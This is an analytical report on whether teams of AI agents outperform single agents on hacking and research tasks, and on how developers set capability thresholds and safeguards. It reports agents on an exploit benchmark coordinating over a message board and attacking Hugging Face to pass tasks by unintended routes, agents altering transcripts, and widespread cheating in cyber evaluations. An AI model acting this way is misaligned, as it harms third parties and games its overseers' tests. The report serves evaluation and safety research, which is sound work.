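Researchers reported gains from teams of hacking agents as early as 2024, but most early systems used one fixed arrangement of agents, which made it hard to tell what the arrangement contributed. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) compared five arrangements with the same prompts, tools and limits on each run. They built 20 small targets, ten web services and ten compiled programs, each with one flaw. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, with the source code visible and with it hidden, and ran each combination once, for a total of 600 runs.

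The table shows how often each arrangement found the flaw and proved it could be exploited. The cost per run is the cost per confirmed flaw multiplied by the overall success rate.

| Arrangement | Which suggestions it tested | Code visible | Code hidden | Overall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Its own list, in order, until one worked | 68.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% | $0.03 |
| Three independent agents | Each agent's own list | 75.0% | 53.3% | 64.2% | $0.09 |
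| Three peers who voted | The most popular suggestion, then the runner-up | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.8% | $0.10 |
| Lead with specialists | The lead's first choice only | 53.3% | 20.0% | 36.7% | $0.04 |
| Hybrid | One suggestion from each of two branches | 71.7% | 31.7% | 51.7% | $0.08 |

Three agents working separately did best. Three agents that voted did worse than one agent, and cost slightly more than the three separate agents. On these figures, an attacker with ten cents to spend on a target would get more from repeated attempts than from teamwork.

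But the arrangements also differed in how many suggestions they could test. The lead's team tested one and came last. The voting team and the hybrid tested at most two. A single agent could work through its whole list, and three independent agents had three lists. Voting also discards a correct suggestion that only one agent has made. The experiment is therefore good evidence against these designs, but it provides little evidence about agents that exchange findings while they work, since the peers exchanged only their votes.

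Repeated attempts helped much less than independent draws would have. With a 50.8% chance of success per attempt, three independent draws would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.492³), but the three agents succeeded 64.2% of the time. Some targets were too hard. On four of the 20, none of the 30 runs produced a working exploit, although the agents often identified the type of flaw when they could read the code. When they couldn't read it, no model succeeded in any arrangement on seven of the ten compiled programs.

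Extra attempts helped more when the code was hidden. Three independent agents beat a single agent by 20 points with the code hidden (95% confidence interval 8 to 33) but by only 6.7 points with it visible (0 to 15). This matters for risk because attackers often can't see the source code of the systems they attack. A developer that tests an agent only once with the code hidden could miss much of what the same agent achieves in three attempts.

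Each target had only 15 to 44 lines of code, and half of all runs finished within 90 seconds, so the agents had almost no work to divide and no time to specialise. David and Gervais don't claim that their results apply to larger systems, and they propose testing the same arrangements on production software. All three models are also well behind today's best.

A second comparison, *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), tested teams and single agents on four models with the same prompts, permissions and time limits. But a person ran the single agent's commands and copied the results back to it, while the team ran its own. A difference between the two could therefore come from teamwork, the person's slower pace, or both. The researchers used a person because, they said, most current models couldn't run arbitrary commands by themselves, but other testers had already let single agents do so for hours at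 a time.

### One agent on a simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. It is a much better test of teamwork than a 40-line program, because an agent has to find and combine many weaknesses.

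AISI appears to have tested agents one at a time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, describes the original set-up as a standard ReAct-style agent, a single model that alternates between reasoning and using tools. The agent's five attempts at the range were independent, and each could use up to 100 million tokens, nearly four times as many as Anthropic's whole team of 45 used.

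AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, has newer results. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI doesn't state how many agents worked on each attempt, and the "simple agent scaffold" it mentions refers to its suite of shorter tasks. Most likely, it kept its original set-up and used a single agent for each attempt.

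A single agent may now be able to carry out a long attack from start to finish, at least on a small network with no active defenders and with initial access already provided. With a 30% chance of success each time, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time, without any cooperation. A team would have to beat that figure to show that sharing information helped on this network.

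The same results show how much a single agent's score can change without a team. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had not completed Cooling Tower, but a later version of what was officially the same model did. AISI also found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so a fair test of a team on this range would have to give the single agent the same total token budget as the team.

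Ten attempts are also too few to detect most gains. Suppose a single agent succeeded three times out of ten and a team six times. Even if the two were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, could appear about a quarter of the time. Running more attempts is expensive, since even ten attempts by a team of ten could use up to 10 billion tokens if each agent had AISI's limit.

These ranges probably don't show everything a team could contribute. Nobody in them notices the attack or tries to stop it, so an agent loses nothing by being slow. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests, and RAND recommends doing so in cyber evaluations generally. Only a range with defenders could test Anderson's argument that attackers working in parallel benefit from acting before anyone responds.

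### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some began to communicate, and many of those attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

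The records show agents using one another's discoveries. Early on July 11, one agent found a first way to extract data from Hugging Face's systems. A second agent reproduced the result and posted its version on the message board, and hundreds of others then stopped their own work to join in. About 11 hours after the first discovery, a third agent gained much deeper access, which the group used to spread through the company's systems. Anderson concludes that the board made the agents more capable and that they might have failed without it.

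Agents also saved time by handing work over. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer saw that its predecessor had already inspected one piece of code, so it decided not to check it again. It later assigned work to many other agents. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments that originated with the newcomer. The team started out flat but developed coordinators within a day, without anyone designing them.

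Most of the 700 participants may have been unnecessary. In METR's account, the attack depended on a few discoveries by a few agents, and a much smaller group might have made them too. A group of hundreds also has hundreds of chances for one agent to get lucky, but that benefit comes from repetition rather than communication. Communication let later agents start from what earlier ones had found, as in the three-discovery example.

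METR goes further and says that the group reached some milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Its clearest examples are experiments in which an agent risked failing its own task to gather information for the others. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn what happens afterwards, but its teammates can. More time wouldn't remove this limit on a lone agent, but the limit is partly a product of the test. A person running agents one after another could save what each attempt revealed and give it to the next, without the agents communicating while they worked.

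METR also cautions that it is hard to tell how much the cooperation achieved, because the difficulty of some milestones can't be judged without further experiments and helpful coordination is difficult to separate from distraction. The records show plenty of distraction, with agents duplicating work, overwriting one another's files and raising false alarms. One agent predicted when a wave of system restarts would arrive and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the restarts never happened.

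The group's largest mistake was a shared one. Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that the benchmark would have accepted. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the benchmark would reject answers obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. A team of agents running almost entirely on one model can pool discoveries well and still miss an error that all its members share.

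### What is missing from the evidence

Nobody ran a comparison group, so we don't know whether one agent with the same goal and several days to work would have broken into Hugging Face, or whether 700 agents working separately would have. The tens of thousands of agents that never joined the board can't serve as a comparison, because most of them had no reason to attack Hugging Face. The agents that found the board had usually been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for other ways to pass.

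The models also had fewer restrictions than those the public uses. Anderson notes that OpenAI used models with reduced refusals for cyber tasks. According to METR, about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters off, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model that METR describes as highly persistent. Reduced refusals are normal in a capability test, but they make the incident weak evidence of what a customer could achieve with a released model. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

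METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small alterations that the agents made. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that this may have led them to "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities", which would favour the conclusion that teamwork mattered.

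METR couldn't repeat the events with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers. Researchers could still run a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. They could put equal-sized groups of agents on a simulated network that takes many steps to break into, give only some groups a message board, and give every group the same number of tokens. They would also need to test a single agent with no time limit, and repeat the runs enough times to tell a real difference from luck.

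## Could a team carry a model past a threshold?

Testing one agent misleads the developer about safeguards only when the threshold lies between that agent's score and the team's higher score. If the threshold is 75 points and the scores are 20 and 40, the developer can release the model with ordinary safeguards either way. If the scores are 80 and 95, the model needs stronger safeguards either way.

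### When a test understates the risk

A test understates the risk when every set-up the developer tried scores below the threshold, and a set-up that a relevant actor can afford reaches it. With a threshold *D* and a safety margin *m*, the developer misses the danger when:

best tested score + *m* < *D* ≤ best affordable score

A set-up here means the model together with its scaffold, the number of agents and the number of attempts. The relevant actor depends on the threshold, and may be a novice, a well-funded group or the developer itself. Which set-ups that actor can use depends on its money, time and equipment.

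Fifty agents that never exchange a message can also meet the condition, provided someone can pay for them and recognise the best result. The three views disagree about different parts of the condition. People who think single-model tests understate the risk expect teams to raise the best affordable score substantially. People who think teams mainly save time expect a rise only when the actor is short of time. Defenders of current practice expect *m* to be large enough.

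### A threshold of 75 points

Wang and colleagues had agents write a program to classify the points of a network, a task called Graph Node Classification. The task is harmless, and nobody has set a danger level for it, but suppose it measured a dangerous ability and the threshold was 75 points.

| Test | Average score | Result | Margin needed to sound the alarm at 75 | Margin needed to cover the team at any threshold |
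|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.1 | Below | 22.9 | 26.9 |
| Best of ten separate agents | 69.1 | Below | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| One team of ten | 79.0 | Above | None | None |

A developer that relied on single runs would need a margin of nearly 27 points to be sure of covering this team. If it reported the best of ten runs, it would need a margin of only ten. Most of the 27-point margin therefore comes from repeated attempts, which a developer can measure without building a team.

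Separate agents also cross the threshold if enough of them attempt the task. The best of 50 averaged 76.8. At Wang and colleagues' rate for graphics chips, those 50 agents cost about $908 and the team of ten cost $182. In this example, teamwork mainly made crossing the threshold cheaper.

The averages also don't show how often each set-up reaches the threshold of 75. If scores follow a normal distribution with the measured spread, a single agent reaches it in about 2.6% of runs, at least one of ten separate agents does so 23% of the time, and a team of ten does so 68% of the time. The model passes the best-of-ten test when judged by its average score, despite that 23% chance of reaching the threshold. An attacker may need only one success, so a developer has to decide whether its threshold applies to the average score or to the probability of reaching a given score.

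One of the 12 tasks, Browser Exploit, is closer to a real danger. Agents try to exploit a web browser flaw that the browser's makers patched in 2024, and they score from 0 to 16 according to the milestones they reach. With the small model, one agent averaged 3.75, the best of ten separate agents averaged 4.98, and a team of ten averaged 5.40. With 100 agents, the best separate agent reached 6.00 and the best team 7.00. Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what several teams can do. On this task, though, the choice of model mattered far more than teamwork. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, separate agents and teams both reached 16. If the threshold had been 10, the stronger model would have crossed it without a team, while the small model would have stayed below it in every set-up the researchers tried.

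### When speed counts as capability

A team that only saves time can still cross a threshold when the path to harm has a deadline. CSIS calls a skill dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a path to harm, and a deadline is a constraint.

Suppose one agent needs *T* hours to complete an attack, and defenders shut intruders out after *R* hours. If *N* agents work *N*^λ times as fast as one, they finish in time when:

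*T*/*N*^λ < *R*, or *N* > (*T*/*R*)^(1/λ)

If the attack takes one agent 40 hours and the defenders need 10 hours, the attacker needs more than 16 agents at λ = 0.5, or at least eight at λ = 0.7. A developer could cover this case without building a team by letting a single agent run for 40 hours and counting a success even if it comes after the first 10. This works only if speed is all the team adds.

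Working in parallel can also make an attack easier to notice. At λ = 0.5, 16 agents do four times as much work in total as one agent would to make the same progress (16^0.5), and every action may leave a trace. If the defenders' software raises an alarm after a fixed number of suspicious actions, the team will have got only a quarter as far as a single agent would have before triggering it. More agents therefore help against defenders who respond slowly, but may not help against software that detects them quickly.

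AI research has no such deadline, but speed counts directly toward Anthropic's threshold because the threshold partly concerns the pace of progress. Thresholds for automated research are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies and gives automated AI research as one example of the capabilities they set thresholds for. A team that does a researcher's job in a third of the time could cross a threshold based on pace, but its speed makes no difference if the threshold depends only on whether a system can do the job.

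Speed matters much less for a biological weapon that takes months of laboratory work, because planning the work in a day instead of a week would hardly change when the weapon was ready.

### Weaker models in a team

Developers choose safeguards for each model separately. If the threshold for stronger safeguards were a score of 75 on Graph Node Classification, GPT-5.6-sol would need them, because a single agent scored 83.0. The small model, Qwen3.8-27B, would not need them, because it scored only 52.1 as a single agent. But a team of ten copies of it scored 79.0, so someone blocked by the stronger model's filters could use a team of the weaker model instead.

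A team can reach a threshold without matching the stronger model. At equal cost, teams of the small model beat GPT-5.6-sol on half the tasks, and they could cross some thresholds on the other half too. But on one of the kernel tasks, the best of ten small-model teams scored 16.5, while a GPT-5.6-sol run scored 20.2, so only GPT-5.6-sol would have crossed a threshold of 18.

Weaker models are especially concerning when their weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If closed models crossed a cyber threshold a year ago, an open model can probably now cross it alone. Teams matter for thresholds that closed models crossed more recently, because a team of open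 models would have to make up only a few months of progress to cross them.

Whether a team can carry a model past a threshold seems to depend on the task. A team of Opus 4.8 agents matched a single Mythos 5 agent at web search, but none of Cohere's same-model coding teams reached the next model's score.

### Work that no program can score

A program scored every solution in the worked example. Without that program, nobody could tell which of the ten separate agents had done best. Choosing a solution at random would give 52.1 on average, losing the 17 points gained from repetition. Someone who could try two of the ten solutions and keep the better one would expect about 59.

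Biological thresholds are closer to this case. The Frontier Model Forum cites laboratory skill as an example of a bottleneck for novices. Ten agents might write ten procedures in an hour, but a novice with one laboratory could need weeks to try each one.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues are weak evidence that teams help less when feedback is slow. One task, working out underground structure from gravity measurements, accepted a solution at most once every 36 minutes, so an agent could submit about 20 in 12 hours. A team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents by 6% on that task. The team's lead was 14% on Graph Node Classification, which accepted a solution every two minutes. The tasks differ in other ways too, so slow feedback may not be the reason for the smaller lead. On the two tasks that gave no official score until the end, the team did 2% better than the best of ten separate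 agents on one and 11% worse on the other. Even on those tasks, agents could test their programs as they went, which they can't do with a laboratory procedure.

Researchers have to study people to find out whether a team of agents helps them with laboratory work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it. It recommends testing people alone, AI alone and the two together, and varying the scaffold and the amount of compute where possible. A team of agents would fit easily into this design.

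The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If 10% of novices succeed without AI and 50% succeed with it, the standard formula for comparing two success rates gives about 28 people per group. But if 20% succeed with one agent and 30% with a team, the formula gives about 480 per group.

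A developer can avoid the larger study by giving one group of novices the best team of agents it can build and comparing them with novices who have no AI. This won't show how much of the help came from teamwork, but the developer doesn't need to know that to apply its threshold. Even this smaller study could take months to plan, run and analyse.

### Who can afford a team

On Graph Node Classification, the cost of a team would exclude very few people.

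| Number of agents | Cost | Best separate agent | Best team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18 | 52.1 | – |
| 10 | $182 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| 50 | $908 | 76.8 | 90.0 |
| 100 | $1,816 | 81.5 | 95.1 |

If the threshold were 75, a novice could cross it with one team of agents for $182. If it were 85, five teams would cross it for $908, while even 100 separate agents would stay below it on average. A single agent running the stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, would cross the threshold of 75 for no more than the cost of a team, so someone with access to both models would need the team only if GPT-5.6-sol refused to help.

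Long attacks with frontier models cost more. AISI allowed a single agent up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated company network, so ten agents with the same allowance could use a billion. At the list prices Wang and colleagues give for GPT-5.6-sol, a billion tokens cost $400 if they are all input the system has already stored, $4,000 if they are new input, and $20,000 if they are output. Agents reread their histories at almost every step, so the cost would probably be nearer the lower end. A criminal group could pay any of these amounts, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns groups with millions of dollars.

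Very large teams are expensive to run. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem took 880,000 agent-hours. Even at the small model's rate of about $1.50 an hour, that would cost $1.3 million, and OpenAI's model was presumably much more expensive. Novices could not afford this, but governments and the developer could. The developer is the relevant actor for thresholds on automated research, so it should test teams as large as the ones its own researchers use.

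### Four remedies

Developers could respond in at least four ways, and could combine them.

| Remedy | Effect in the worked example | Main cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider safety margins | A margin of 27 points covers the team | False alarms | Gains larger than the developer expected |
| A few standard teams in every test | The team scores 79.0 and crosses the threshold | More computing, and more results to check | Better teams, or teams that include other companies' models |
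| Scores at several budgets and team sizes | Scores range from 52.1 to 95.1 | Many more runs | Budgets and teams beyond the range tested |
| Thresholds for deployed systems | The result depends on what each customer runs | Separate tests for every system | Attackers, who won't submit theirs for testing |

A wider margin below the threshold is the easiest option to adopt, but it can lead to unnecessary safeguards. On the task of placing advertisements on a grid, one agent averaged 62.0, and the best of ten teams of ten agents averaged 77.8. If the threshold were 80, none of these set-ups would reach it. But a 27-point margin would trigger safeguards at 53, and the developer would restrict a model that stayed below the threshold in every test.

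Testing a model in standard teams lets the developer measure the gain for that model instead of assuming it. Ten runs with teams of ten would have cost about $1,816 for the small model on Graph Node Classification and given an average accurate to within about five points. Larger teams are harder to arrange. A single team of 100 on a kernel task needed 100 separate computing environments, 100 graphics chips to score the results and 40 more to run the model, all for the same 12 hours.

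Testers also have to check how a team got its score. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a team, an agent that finds a way to cheat can tell the others. Wang and colleagues excluded runs on two kernel tasks because agents had found a known way to get a high score without doing the work.

Institutes already have reason to report scores at several budgets, although the evidence comes mainly from giving agents more computing rather than more teammates. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit on computing changed agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the tests covered seven benchmarks and that success rates rose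 by up to 25 percent, with newer models gaining disproportionately. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

Notes on measuring model ability from METR (2026) suggest that a single score at a reasonable budget is enough if the score hardly changes with spending, but that the measure has to take spending into account if the score keeps rising. On Graph Node Classification, the best score rose from 52.1 to 95.1 as spending increased a hundredfold, so a single score would be badly misleading. A developer could choose the budget of the actor it is worried about and apply the threshold to the best score at that budget.

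Some testers already count repeated attempts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that the institute mainly reports Pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@k resembles the best-of-ten row in the worked example, where the remaining gap was ten points instead of 27. An institute that reports Pass@k could measure that gap by rerunning the test with a forum for the same *k* agents.

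The remaining remedy, applying thresholds to the systems people deploy, has some basis in what companies have already promised. Raman and colleagues note that 16 companies agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to define thresholds for severe risks from "a model or system". By contrast, laws that cover models based on the computing used to train them can't account for teams, because running more copies of a model requires no further training.

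In August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommended that organisations test the assembled system by letting all the agents interact in a controlled environment, arranged as they will be in use. The test runs over many rounds because some failures take time to develop. This kind of test suits a company that knows which agents it will run, such as a developer testing its own research teams, but a developer that sells access to a model can't test every system its customers build.

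A company could instead watch for dangerous teams after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists two relevant research priorities. One is monitoring groups of deployed agents so that companies can detect and stop coordinated misuse, and the other is adversarial testing of agents working together. Neither is a requirement, and the report says that practices for multi-agent systems are still less mature than others. Monitoring could catch a hundred agents attacking one network from a single company's servers, but it would be much harder if the attacker ran an open model on its own computers.

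Governments are also working on common methods. An international network of AI institutes, including those of the UK, the US and Japan, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI (2026). Members meeting in Seoul discussed open problems in evaluating agents. NIST, the US standards agency, has started an initiative on standards for AI agents, to make agents trustworthy and able to work together. Shared standards could make teams easier to monitor, but also easier to build from different companies' models.

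### Choosing which teams to test

There are far too many possible teams to test, so standard teams would leave most of them untested. This is less of a problem because gains often level off at small team sizes. For Opus 5.5, gains were much smaller beyond ten agents, and Wang and colleagues saw average scores fall in their largest teams. If this is typical, a developer can learn most of what it needs from teams of about ten agents.

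But a developer that picks the wrong small team size could miss the gain. With 100 agents on Graph Node Classification, 20 teams of five scored 77.6, lower than the 81.5 scored by 100 separate agents. Ten teams of ten scored 95.1, and two teams of 50 scored the maximum of 100. A developer that tested only teams of five would have concluded that teamwork didn't help on this task. Testing three sizes, such as 5, 10 and 50, would have avoided that mistake. The best size may also change as developers train models to cooperate, so they would have to check it again for new models.

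The number of teams matters as well as their size. A single team of ten agents averaged 79.0, while the best of ten such teams averaged 95.1. A developer that tested only one team would need a margin of about 16 points to account for an actor who could run ten.

Levelling off doesn't answer the objection about mixed teams, because the number of possible combinations grows with every new model. The evidence on lead agents helps a little, since the lead's ability mattered most in Anthropic's search tests and Cohere's coding tests. A developer could therefore test its strongest model as the lead with only a few kinds of worker.

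Testers could also save money by using single-agent results to decide which models need a team test. Across the 12 tasks, a team of ten averaged between 0.5 and 4.4 standard deviations above a single agent. A developer could therefore test a team whenever the threshold was within five standard deviations of the single agent's average. On Graph Node Classification, the threshold of 75 was 1.9 standard deviations away, so a developer following this rule would have tested a team.

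The rule would be less reliable against an actor who can run many teams. On the formal mathematics task, the best of ten teams scored 11 standard deviations above the average single agent. If the threshold had been 50 points, the single agent's average of 3.5 would have seemed safely below it, and the developer would have wrongly skipped testing teams.
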